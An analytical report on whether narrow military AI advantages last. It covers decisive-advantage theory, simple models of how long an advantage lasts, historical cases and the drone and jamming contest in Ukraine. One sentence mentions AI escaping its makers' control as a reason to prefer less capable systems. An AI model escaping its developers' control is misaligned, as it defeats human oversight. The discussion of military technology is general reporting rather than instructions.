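# How Rivals Counter, Copy and Bypass Narrow Military AI Advantages

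## What a narrow military AI advantage is and why its duration matters

A narrow military AI advantage is a lead in AI systems built for one military task or domain, such as finding targets in drone video, steering attack drones or breaking into an enemy's computers. It differs from a lead in general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. Some people who study war and AI think a state well ahead in one military use of AI could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Others argue that specialised military leads rarely last, because rivals counter them, copy them or switch to ways of fighting where they hardly matter.

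Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) places AI systems on a continuum. At the narrow end are programs like AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. At the other end is a superintelligence, still hypothetical when he wrote, that could solve a very wide class of problems. Armed forces can use narrow AI to direct robots, such as a swarm of drones, or to sort information, as in Project Maven, an American programme for automating the analysis of drone video. They can also use it to help commanders by making forecasts from large amounts of data. Horowitz likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. If he is right, a lead in narrow AI always appears as a lead in some other capability, such as drones, targeting or hacking, and a rival can attack that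 capability without a better algorithm, for example by jamming a drone's radio link.

The most ambitious hope for a lead in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination". Its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The lead this requires changes over time, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. A state that can destroy every rival still cannot give them orders if they can destroy it in return.

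Most of this debate concerns general AI, but narrow AI also matters because a state could still hold tools that are superhuman at a single task, as AlphaGo was at Go, even if governments agreed to restrict general AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose subject is general AI, allow that specific capabilities might also be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open which capabilities would be decisive, and raises the possibility that a state might deliberately pursue one of them, since less capable AI is less likely to escape its makers' control.

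### The 2026 war with Iran as an example

Having the better weapon, winning the battle and dominating the enemy afterwards are different things. In the war that the United States fought with Iran in early 2026, American aircraft were the better weapon and won the battle for the air, but the United States did not go on to dominate Iran. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts more than 13,000 US strikes in the 39 days from 28 February to 8 April. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars. When the article came out in late June, the Iranian government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the sea outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil.

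The war is a limited example because it did not test a lead in AI; the article attributes the American success to traditional airpower. Eleven weeks after the fighting stopped, it is also early to judge what each side gained.

Older wars support the same conclusion, though. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that a lack of military power was not what kept the United States from imposing the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, adds Vietnam, and concludes that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools and have violently resisted attempts at contact. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because no industrial state has wanted the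 island enough to take it by force. The same objection applies to a lesser degree to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where Washington had limited stakes and eventually chose to leave. Still, superiority did not by itself produce obedience in any of these wars, and opponents could adapt during the years Washington spent trying to impose its will.

### Why the length of a lead matters

A leader therefore needs time to win with its new capability and then to turn that win into a lasting gain. The time it has, called the window of advantage, runs from when it fields the capability until a rival has countered, copied or bypassed it. Dating either end takes some care. A two-year window would be ample in a six-week war but might matter very little in a forty-year rivalry.

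How long states expect a window to last also affects what they do before and during it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses nuclear weapons as an example. A state that has the bomb, and expects its rival to have one next year, can strike now or lose its advantage; the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. A rival that sees the bomb coming can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the same danger in a race to superintelligence, where the state that is behind might think a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is less risky than waiting.

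Weisiger concludes that leaders who expect the advantages of going first to be small have little reason for secrecy, haste or preventive war. By the same reasoning, a false belief that a lead will be permanent could cause a war over an advantage that would have faded anyway.

### Countering, copying and bypassing

Counter-adaptation is a change in a rival's equipment or tactics that reduces the effect of the leader's capability. For example, when soldiers hang netting over a road to catch small drones, the drones do less damage even though they are no less capable than before.

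Copying, or diffusion, is the spread of a capability by purchase, imitation, theft or independent development. Horowitz gives the example of the machine gun, which was useful for attacking while only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Copying can therefore change what a weapon is useful for, as well as remove one side's advantage.

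Bypassing, or circumvention, means fighting in a place or manner that makes the stronger side's advantage count for little. An army that would lose a tank battle in open country can draw the fight into a city, where tank crews see badly and cannot manoeuvre. Iran did this on a larger scale in 2026. It could not win in the air, so it put pressure on its neighbours and on shipping.

Of these responses, only copying requires the rival to be good at the technology, so a state far behind in AI may still be able to end another state's lead in it.

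### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, the case against lasting narrow leads runs like this:

1. Rivals notice a lead, at the latest when its holder uses it.
2. They have strong reasons to respond.
3. At least one response (a counter, a copy or a bypass) is usually available.
4. The response usually arrives before the lead has settled the conflict.
5. AI is no exception.

If all five hold, a narrow military AI advantage will usually end before its holder can turn it into dominance. Weisiger makes nearly the whole argument, but about general AI. If anything, that helps the sceptic, because limits that would constrain a general machine intelligence ought to constrain a targeting program too.

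The safest assumption is that rivals will notice a lead and want to respond. Weisiger writes that any technology that gives one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. Cyber weapons fit this pattern less well, because a victim may not know for a long time that anyone has broken in.

Weisiger draws a more interesting argument from game theory for his claim that some response is usually available. A player who picks at random among several plans, in well-chosen proportions, is using a mixed strategy. Even a clever opponent who knows those proportions exactly cannot know which plan is coming, and so will lose some of the time. On the ground, defenders can disperse, hide and trade territory for time, so even a brilliant attacker who finds the way through with the fewest losses will still take some. Weisiger is less convincing on computers. He says that AI would have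 no reliable way around an air gap, which means keeping a critical system off every outside network. That claim depends heavily on the word "reliable", because the Stuxnet worm got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

The weakest of the general premises is that rivals respond in time. Weisiger describes the German conquest of France in 1940 as a gamble that French and British generals could have defeated if they had recognized the German plan sooner. They did not, and France fell in six weeks. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one reader gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Even with that correction,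 neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had time to catch up.

The atomic bomb further complicates premise 4. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, calls the bomb decisive in settling the Second World War but finds it much less clear that coming second or third to it mattered in the Cold War. The two cases differed in how long the conflict had left to run when the weapon appeared. A sceptic should therefore claim only that responses usually arrive in time in long rivalries between capable states, which is a narrower and much better claim than the premise as it stands.

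Most of the dispute is about whether AI is an exception. Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, for the view that it is not. Wang wrote in December 2025 that China's models trail America's, but not by years. He concluded that the United States should not expect a monopoly unless a decisive advantage is "decisive immediately."

There are two objections to this. The first is that machines that decide or invent far faster than people might end a conflict, perhaps with some "wonder weapon", before any response is ready. The second is that a lead might reinforce itself, either because AI helps to build better AI or because the leader uses its strength to hold rivals back.

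### Bostrom's opposing view

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that open publication of AI research would make the race closer, leaving computing power and data as the main differences between developers. But copying takes time and effort, so the originator of an idea may have an effective monopoly on it for a while, even if anyone can read about it. His case for lasting dominance rests on what a leader could do during that time.

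*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton could arise if a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gave one agency a decisive lead. That agency could then stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on, and with good enough surveillance the arrangement might last forever. Rivals must be free to act if they are to counter, copy or bypass an advantage, and Bostrom's leader would use its temporary lead to remove that freedom.

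In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines robot factories producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and an advantage that would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the more general belief that, past a certain point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it.

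According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual gain with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed about the need for suddenness in the discussion under Grace's post. He thought very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Weisiger doubts that AI could undermine nuclear retaliation, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. That is true of present technology, but an AI system for tracking submarines and mobile launchers would be an attempt to change it. If any narrow tool could be decisive between nuclear powers, it would probably be one of this kind.

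Bostrom's account otherwise transfers poorly to narrow tools. The leader he describes has an AI that can work on whatever problem comes next, while a program that picks targets cannot design a new sensor when the enemy learns to fool the old one. He also expects a machine to press an advantage where people would hesitate. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many human restraints, such as wariness of staking everything on even odds, would not apply to an artificial system. A narrow tool leaves the decision with a human government, which still has those restraints. The exception to worry about is a system whose one narrow task is AI research.

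## How to reckon how long an advantage lasts

A simple model helps to judge whether a leader can gain something lasting before its advantage ends. The model is an informal way to keep track of the factors involved, devised for this report rather than taken from the literature.

The window is the time a rival takes to notice the new capability plus the time its quickest response takes:

window = T(notice) + min[T(counter), T(copy), T(bypass)]

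A lead can be decisive only if

T(scale) + T(settle) < window

where T(scale) runs from first fielding until the leader has enough of the capability to matter, and T(settle) runs from then until the rival accepts a political settlement.

Suppose a state fields a new targeting program and its rival notices after two months. The rival would then need four months to build convincing decoys, six to move its forces into cities, or eighteen to copy the program. The advantage lasts six months, which is the two months before the rival notices plus the four it needs to build decoys. If the leader needs five months to equip its army and three more to force a settlement, the decoys will be ready two months too soon. Secrecy about algorithms prolongs an advantage only when copying is the rival's quickest option, so guarding this program well enough to make copying take three years would still leave the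 leader with six months.

T(notice) can also be zero, since a rival with good spies may have its response ready on the day the capability appears. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a US Air Force thesis, Brow (2017) argues that four conditions determine how long an advantage lasts: security, the political context, a state's scientific and industrial capacity, and how well it builds the technology into its forces and strategy. Brow compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, and treats radar as the short-lived advantage and stealth as the long one. He also argues that the duration depends on the rival, since a lead over a terrorist group should outlast a lead over a state with similar laboratories.

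There are some historical figures for T(scale). Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, mention that Tsarist Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had two million, enough for all its soldiers. The Royal Navy began sheathing its large warships in copper in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786. That was fast by civilian standards (only 18 percent of British merchant ships had copper by 1816), but longer than many wars last. An army can install software much faster, though any new drones or radios it needs still have to be manufactured.

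### When an advantage wears away gradually

The model so far treats every response as complete, while in practice part of an advantage usually survives. A second formula allows for that:

A(t) = A0[r + (1 − r)2^(−t/h)]

Here A0 is the initial advantage, r is the share of it that survives every response, and h is the half-life of the rest, meaning the time in which that part falls by half. Say one side's drones hit 80 percent of their targets and the enemy's hit 20 percent, so that A0 is 60 percentage points. Let h be two months and r be 10 percent. After six months:

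A(6) = 60 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−3)] = 60 × 0.2125 ≈ 13 points

The lead falls from 60 points to 33 after two months and about 20 after four, and it never drops below 6. If the leader can restore the full 60 points with an update every two months, its lead stays at or above 33. A state that keeps updating on time could therefore stay ahead for years with tools that each last a few months. Drone makers and jammers in Ukraine have been in roughly this kind of contest, with some cycles as short as weeks.

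The values of h and r are invented, and the smooth curve is a simplification. A real countermeasure might have no effect for three months and then work almost overnight, once the enemy has enough jammers along the front.

### The Red Queen curve

It would be better to estimate the half-life of an advantage from data. The closest thing to a measured law of adaptation in war is a pattern in the timing of insurgent and terrorist attacks, which Johnson, Carran and colleagues published in *Science* in 2011. They named their explanation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. The insurgents are the Red Queen, and the army fighting them is the Blue King.

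Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), sets out the method. They used a public record of coalition deaths, iCasualties, covering Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, in both cases until summer 2010. A fatal day was one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. To the gaps between successive fatal days they fitted the curve

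τn = τ1·n^(−b)

where τ1 is the gap between the first two fatal days, τn is the nth gap, and b sets how fast the gaps shrink. If b is 0 the pace stays constant. If b is 1, the tenth gap is a tenth as long as the first.

Surprisingly, b depended on the first gap, τ1. Across the Afghan provinces it followed the line b = 0.91·log10(τ1) − 1.25, which accounts for about nine tenths of the variation (R² = 0.9). A province where the first gap was 100 days would have a b of 0.57 and a tenth gap of about 27 days. Johnson and colleagues could therefore estimate fatal days years ahead from the first gap alone, and they report that even their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude.

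Rearranging the equation shows that the provinces' fitted curves all pass near the same point, a gap of about 24 days at around the thirteenth fatal day, wherever they start. Some of this may come from fitting lines to noisy data, because a line that starts too high will also tend to be too steep.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve by modeling the insurgents' lead as a random walk that moves one step up or down with each coin toss. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of n. If a bigger lead makes fatal days more frequent, the gaps between them shrink as n^(−0.5), and the measured values of b scatter around 0.5. In this model, b would be near 0 if the army countered every advance at once, and 1 or more if it never adapted. In Iraq, the gaps began to lengthen at about the time of the American troop surge, which Johnson and colleagues interpret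 as the Blue King (the military) pulling ahead.

The curve may not measure adaptation. Braconnier (2011), in *Predicting random violence by mathematics*, reported it as a case of practice making perfect, but Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, rejects that reading. He writes that the theory covers any cause of a changing lead, including more insurgents or fewer soldiers. This breadth makes the theory harder to refute, but also less informative about how quickly either side adapted.

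Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar acceleration across 910 groups, with an exponent close to 1. In their account, attacks bring in recruits who form new cells that work in parallel, so the organisation strikes more often even though no cell has become faster. Their simulation produces the curve without including any government response. Among 80 groups with size estimates, the larger ones attacked at shorter intervals. Johnson fairly objects that nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each province, but without those counts he cannot rule out their explanation.

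Counting only fatal attacks is another weakness. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that the 440 fatal bomb attacks studied in Afghanistan were about 2 percent of the 21,000 or more roadside bombs that exploded or were found. For Iraq the share was about 1.4 percent. Johnson and colleagues left out attacks without coalition deaths because these happened almost daily and so had no gaps to analyse. This makes statistical sense, but it means that a tactic that made most bombs harmless would be visible only through the few that still killed.

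In other cases, the gaps between attacks follow a different pattern or have a different cause. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* describes gaps that shrink over the first half of the run-up to a very deadly attack and lengthen over the second. In American drone campaigns, according to *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014), a delay between strikes probably reflects constraints on the attacker, such as political opposition at home, more than the targets' actions.

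The curve is therefore decent evidence that a weaker side can increase the burden on a stronger one for years. We cannot use it to estimate a half-life for the erosion formula, because it tracks how often soldiers died but does not show why.

### How far apart opponents usually are

Another way to estimate how long an advantage lasts is to look at how large technology gaps are when wars happen. Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military power, found in *Military Power* (2004) that opponents in the land wars of 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology. He calls this comparison of one side's weapons with its opponent's "dyadic technology". Biddle was testing the idea that better technology explains victory. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes how he compared it with two other explanations, superior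 numbers and force employment, which means how an army uses what it has.

A gap that small suggests technology alone cannot explain many of those wars, and it fits the sceptical view that large leads between warring states are uncommon. Biddle gives the most weight to skill. According to Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, he had attributed even the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War mainly to a difference in skill.

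The three-year figure measures the average gap between two armies when they fought, not how long an advantage lasts. Two armies can stay three years apart for decades. An average can also hide a few wars with very wide gaps. And if two armies have tanks and aircraft of similar age, the figure would not show that one has a narrow lead in, say, jamming.

Some technologies improve more in three years than others. Alach's *Slowing Military Change* found that new generations of fighters, tanks and cruisers were taking longer to arrive and improving less on their predecessors. Electronics and computing were a partial exception. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so a three-year gap in AI would be very large.

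### The needle gun

Prussia's needle gun is a useful test because in this case the leader won before its advantage ran out. The rifle loaded at the breech, the rear end of the barrel, while most soldiers still rammed powder and ball down the muzzle. Hariri and Wingender note that breech-loaders fired three to five times as fast. A soldier could also reload one lying down, where he was much harder to hit.

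Prussia went to war with Austria in mid-June 1866, won the main battle at Königgrätz on 3 July and had a preliminary peace by 26 July. The war took seven weeks, too little time for Austria to give its infantry a new rifle. Prussia had re-equipped before the war, so T(scale) had already passed. Bismarck, who ran Prussian policy, also kept T(settle) short by asking for fairly little. Austria gave up its role in German affairs but lost no territory to Prussia. If he had wanted to rule Vienna, T(settle) would have been much longer.

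The rifle was not new, which complicates the model. Prussia had adopted it in 1841 and used it against Denmark in 1864, when Austrian troops fought on the same side. Austria had noticed the needle gun long before 1866, but many officers of the time, in Austria and elsewhere, thought soldiers with quick-loading rifles would waste their ammunition. T(notice) therefore has to include the time it takes to convince a rival, which was about 25 years in this case. This casts doubt on the sceptic's premise that rivals want to respond.

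Königgrätz convinced other armies of the value of breech-loading rifles. France adopted its own, the Chassepot, in 1866, with roughly twice the needle gun's range. It went to war in 1870 with the better rifle and lost. The German armies were larger and mobilised faster, and their steel breech-loading artillery outranged the French guns. France's lead in rifles lasted almost no time in practice, because Prussia already had the artillery to counter it when the war began.

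France lost despite having the better rifle, so the needle gun may have helped Prussia less in 1866 than its reputation suggests. Hariri and Wingender claim only that it helped. Prussia also had an excellent general staff and good railways, and Austria was fighting Italy at the same time.

### Selection bias

Lists of military advantages that failed to last seldom include the needle gun, which shows their selection bias, meaning that the way the cases were gathered makes one answer more likely than another. A lead that wins a war in seven weeks leaves no time for a countermeasure, so historians remember it as a victory, whereas a long war produces many countermeasures. Someone who collects examples of countermeasures will therefore find plenty, even if most leads lasted as long as their owners needed. A collection of famous conquests would have the opposite bias and make leads look far more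 decisive than they are.

All of the studies above have this problem to some degree. Johnson and colleagues could not plot about half the provinces in Afghanistan and Iraq because those provinces had too few fatal days, and by their own theory the army was ahead there. Biddle's average covers only states that fought, so it leaves out any that gave in because the gap was hopeless. Hariri and Wingender come closest to a fair sample, with 29 technologies and every state since 1816. But they included an improved weapon only if it came into widespread use, so their sample would miss an improvement that nobody managed to copy. They also record only adoption, so a state that countered or bypassed a weapon looks the same in their data as one that did nothing.

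A fairer count would list new capabilities when states first fielded them, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow each until a rival answered it or a settlement made the answer irrelevant. Leads that were still unanswered would be recorded as lasting "at least this long", as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are alive when a trial ends. Leaving them out would make the average lead look too short. This count would put the needle gun's lead over Austria at about 25 years and the American atomic monopoly at four.

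## How drones and jamming have countered each other in Ukraine

In Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, which began in February 2022, analysts often know when a weapon reached the front and when a countermeasure followed, and for a few weapons they have hit rates from before and after. Many of the countermeasures have been forms of electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and navigation systems. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, told Laichter and Moroziuk for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) that "any advantage you get is temporary." Evidence from the war mostly supports him, although some countermeasures took weeks and others took many months, and a few weapons have lost only part of their effect.

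### Bayraktar drones and satellite-guided weapons

Ukraine had the first success with drones. In the opening weeks of the war, its Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish-made drones with a 12-metre wingspan and small guided bombs, destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers. Russian columns were moving quickly and their air defences were badly coordinated. By the summer of 2022 the front had settled, Russia had radars, missiles and jammers in place behind it, and Ukraine rarely flew the TB2 there. Russia already owned the air defences it needed, and organising them took perhaps three or four months.

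The American HIMARS rocket launcher, which arrived in June 2022, kept its edge for longer. Its guided rockets correct their course using GPS signals, which are so faint when they reach the earth that a jammer on the ground can drown them out. In 2024 the Washington Post, which had obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of Western weapons, reported that HIMARS hit ammunition depots and command posts during the first year. One senior Ukrainian official said that jamming had made it "completely ineffective" by the second. Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, but jamming could push them 50 feet or more off course. A rocket that far off may still set fire to a large depot, but it would miss a pontoon bridge and land in the water.

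The best figures are for Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell. Ukrainian researchers gathered data on nearly 3,000 of these shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Confirmed hits fell from a peak of 55 percent to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times report. If the peak was in January, when the decline began, the hit rate halved about every two months, since three halvings take 55 percent to just under 7. The half-life h in the erosion formula is then two months, with r, the share that survives, set to zero.

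That estimate is rough, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody observed where many of them landed, according to the Ukrainian study. The starting hit rate is also uncertain. Kyiv Post reports that at worst one shell in 19 hit, and that the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Those figures imply that a shell cost about $100,000 and that one in three hit at the start, rather than one in two. The hit rate fell steeply from either starting point, and Washington eventually stopped sending the shells. Gunners gave them up partly because of jamming and partly because each shot needed slow calculations and programming.

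Other satellite-guided weapons did better. JDAM kits, which turn ordinary aircraft bombs into guided ones, surprised the Russians in February 2023. Within weeks the kits' success rate dropped, and some bombs missed by three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that pointed to the same problem. The United States and the manufacturers delivered an improved version in May. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate reached a low in July but was above 60 percent for much of the year. The update therefore preserved a good part of the advantage.

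A smaller bomb, the GBU-39, reached Ukraine in November 2023 and hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time when dropped from aircraft, but the ground-launched version failed. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of one adapted weapon that soldiers would "try it three times and then they just throw it aside." Outside experts took him to mean the ground-launched GBU-39. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile resists jamming better because it can compare the ground below with a stored map as well as use GPS, though Russian air defences have still shot some down. Jamming generally did the most harm to weapons that relied heavily on one signal.

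### FPV drones and the fight over the radio link

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot flies using video from its camera, often as a one-way weapon. Both armies were using them widely by 2023. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, while more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

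The drones' weak point was the radio link to their pilots. Russian troops placed small jammers on or near valuable equipment, each protecting a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and used larger ones to cover whole areas. An FPV drone would often lose contact with its pilot in the last seconds of an attack, when it most needed steering.

Drone crews responded to jamming by changing frequency. Molloy reports that FPV control links mostly used two radio bands in 2023 but had spread over many hundreds of megahertz by 2025. With each new band, an army needed more jamming equipment to get the same protection, and neither jammer makers nor jammer crews could cover the whole range along the whole front. Drone makers also switched from analogue video, which an enemy could watch with an ordinary receiver, to digital links that hop between frequencies.

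Jamming units also became more subtle. An officer whose unit helps protect Kyiv told Laichter and Moroziuk that some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal. By switching its jammer on and off, his unit can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also imitate the drone's operator and send a false command to reconnect, after which the drone fell. His maps show Russian flight paths bending around the unit's position once its jammer was working. A jammer can therefore help even if it brings nothing down, because a longer route leaves a drone with less range.

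These contests left drones with a fairly low success rate. In interviews for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Ukrainian operators said that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded on only 10 to 15 percent of missions, though very skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 percent. Jamming caused only some of the failures, since pilots also make mistakes, hills block the signal, targets move, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones.

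### Fibre-optic control

In 2024 Russian troops began to use FPV drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre instead of by radio, so jamming has no effect on them. Ukraine copied the idea, and its own fibre-optic drones were common at the front by 2025. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

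Troops can still stop a fibre-optic drone with a net, a shotgun or another drone, and the fibre can snag or break. The price of fibre also limits the use of these drones. Good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. At that price, the fibre for a drone with a 30-kilometre range costs nearly $1,000. Some Ukrainian makers have gone back to wireless control or to satellite terminals, which cost about $300. Russia buys its fibre centrally and in bulk from Chinese suppliers, while Ukrainian manufacturers depend on hundreds of separate companies and intermediaries.

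So jammers are still useful even when most drones in a unit no longer depend on radio. They have lost much of their power to stop attacks, but they still make attacks more expensive. If an army switched off its jammers, its enemy could go back to cheaper radio-controlled drones.

### Automatic steering to the target

Another answer to jamming is terminal guidance, which uses AI to steer a drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot flies the drone into the area, finds a vehicle and marks it, and a small onboard computer then tracks the vehicle in the camera image and steers towards it. If the drone locks on from a kilometre away, a jammer with a range of 300 metres cuts the pilot's link only after the drone has started steering itself. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, far less than 30 kilometres of fibre costs. The module is a less complete solution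 than fibre, because the pilot still needs a working radio link until the target is in view.

CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached and engaged their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit could then expect to need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a higher starting point, with accuracy rising from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. CSIS gives the same starting range for highly skilled pilots flying by hand, so the two estimates may describe pilots with different levels of skill. If so, autonomous navigation helps beginners far more than experts. This fits with the CSIS finding that soldiers learned to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

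The widely quoted CSIS figure deserves some caution. It comes from interviews rather than trials, and some interviewees make the systems. A drone counted as successful if it arrived within a "reasonable radius" of the target, where it might damage a tank without destroying it. Ukraine also had few of these drones. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The success rate of the first small batches is weak evidence of how well the system would work after Russian troops had encountered it thousands of times.

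Decoys and camouflage can already mislead software that recognises targets, and Ukrainian engineers must keep retraining their models on new footage. Fog and darkness can also make an ordinary camera useless, whether a person or software is steering the drone.

By mid-2026 the narrower AI functions had become routine, but according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, nobody had fielded a drone that could plan its route, find and choose a target, and strike without human help. Russia's V2U had come closest. The same analysis also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", which seems to contradict that judgement, so its real abilities remain unclear. A typical strike by a single FPV drone still took three to six people. The work is usually divided as in Ukraine's TFL-1 system, where a person chooses the target and the drone can finish the attack alone if it loses its link.

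### Shaheds, interceptors and decoys

In the autumn of 2022, Russia also began attacking Ukraine's cities with Shahed drones, slow one-way weapons designed in Iran. It later built its own versions in large numbers. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. It also sends cheap decoys among the armed drones to make the defenders waste ammunition.

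Ukraine used guns, missiles and jamming against Russian drones, then developed interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones and cost much less than missiles. Russia turned increasingly to jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder to catch. Euronews's *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 some Ukrainian units were stopping about 80 percent of them. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* attributes most of this improvement to interceptor drones, but this is an inference because Ukraine has not disclosed how it improved.

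Jet engines still seem to help Russian drones get past Ukraine's defenses. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives Ukrainian General Staff figures for the week of 22 to 28 November, when Ukraine stopped 77.4 percent of jet-powered drones and 91 percent of the others. A jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 percent of the roughly 1,900 drones Russia launched and about four-fifths of those Ukraine failed to stop. The comparison is only approximate because the General Staff has an interest in reporting success and the slower, non-jet group includes unarmed decoys.

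Ukraine has also added other defences. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, says that Kyiv installed jamming equipment at hundreds of sites within weeks to cut the radio links that let Russian operators steer Shaheds remotely. According to a social media post reproduced in the Bulgarian article *Украйна с ново решение*, this forced Russia to pause and upgrade its drones. In late November, a Ukrainian laser brought down a jet-powered drone for the first time, after cloud and fog had hampered earlier attempts (Heins, 2026, *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time*).

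Some defences at the front are simple. Both armies hang nets to catch FPV drones, and the nets work equally well whether a drone uses radio, fibre or AI. Ukraine also moves many supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees.

### Losing an advantage through a supplier

An army can also lose an advantage because a company stops providing a service. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, gives troops a fast connection almost anywhere and is difficult to jam. Ukraine had used it since 2022. Russian units obtained terminals through unofficial channels and used them for communication. They also mounted some on attack drones, which let pilots steer the drones far beyond ordinary radio range.

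On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian use of Starlink. Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals the same month, so that unregistered ones would no longer connect. Russia lost this capability because Ukraine persuaded SpaceX to act, not because Ukraine built a better jammer or drone. Russian troops had no equivalent network ready to replace it.

It is hard to say how much ground Russia lost because of the loss of Starlink. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, note that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days that February, but they attribute the gain largely to the greater scale of Ukrainian drone operations. The Starlink loss probably helped Ukraine too, since it made Russian units harder to coordinate at about the same time.

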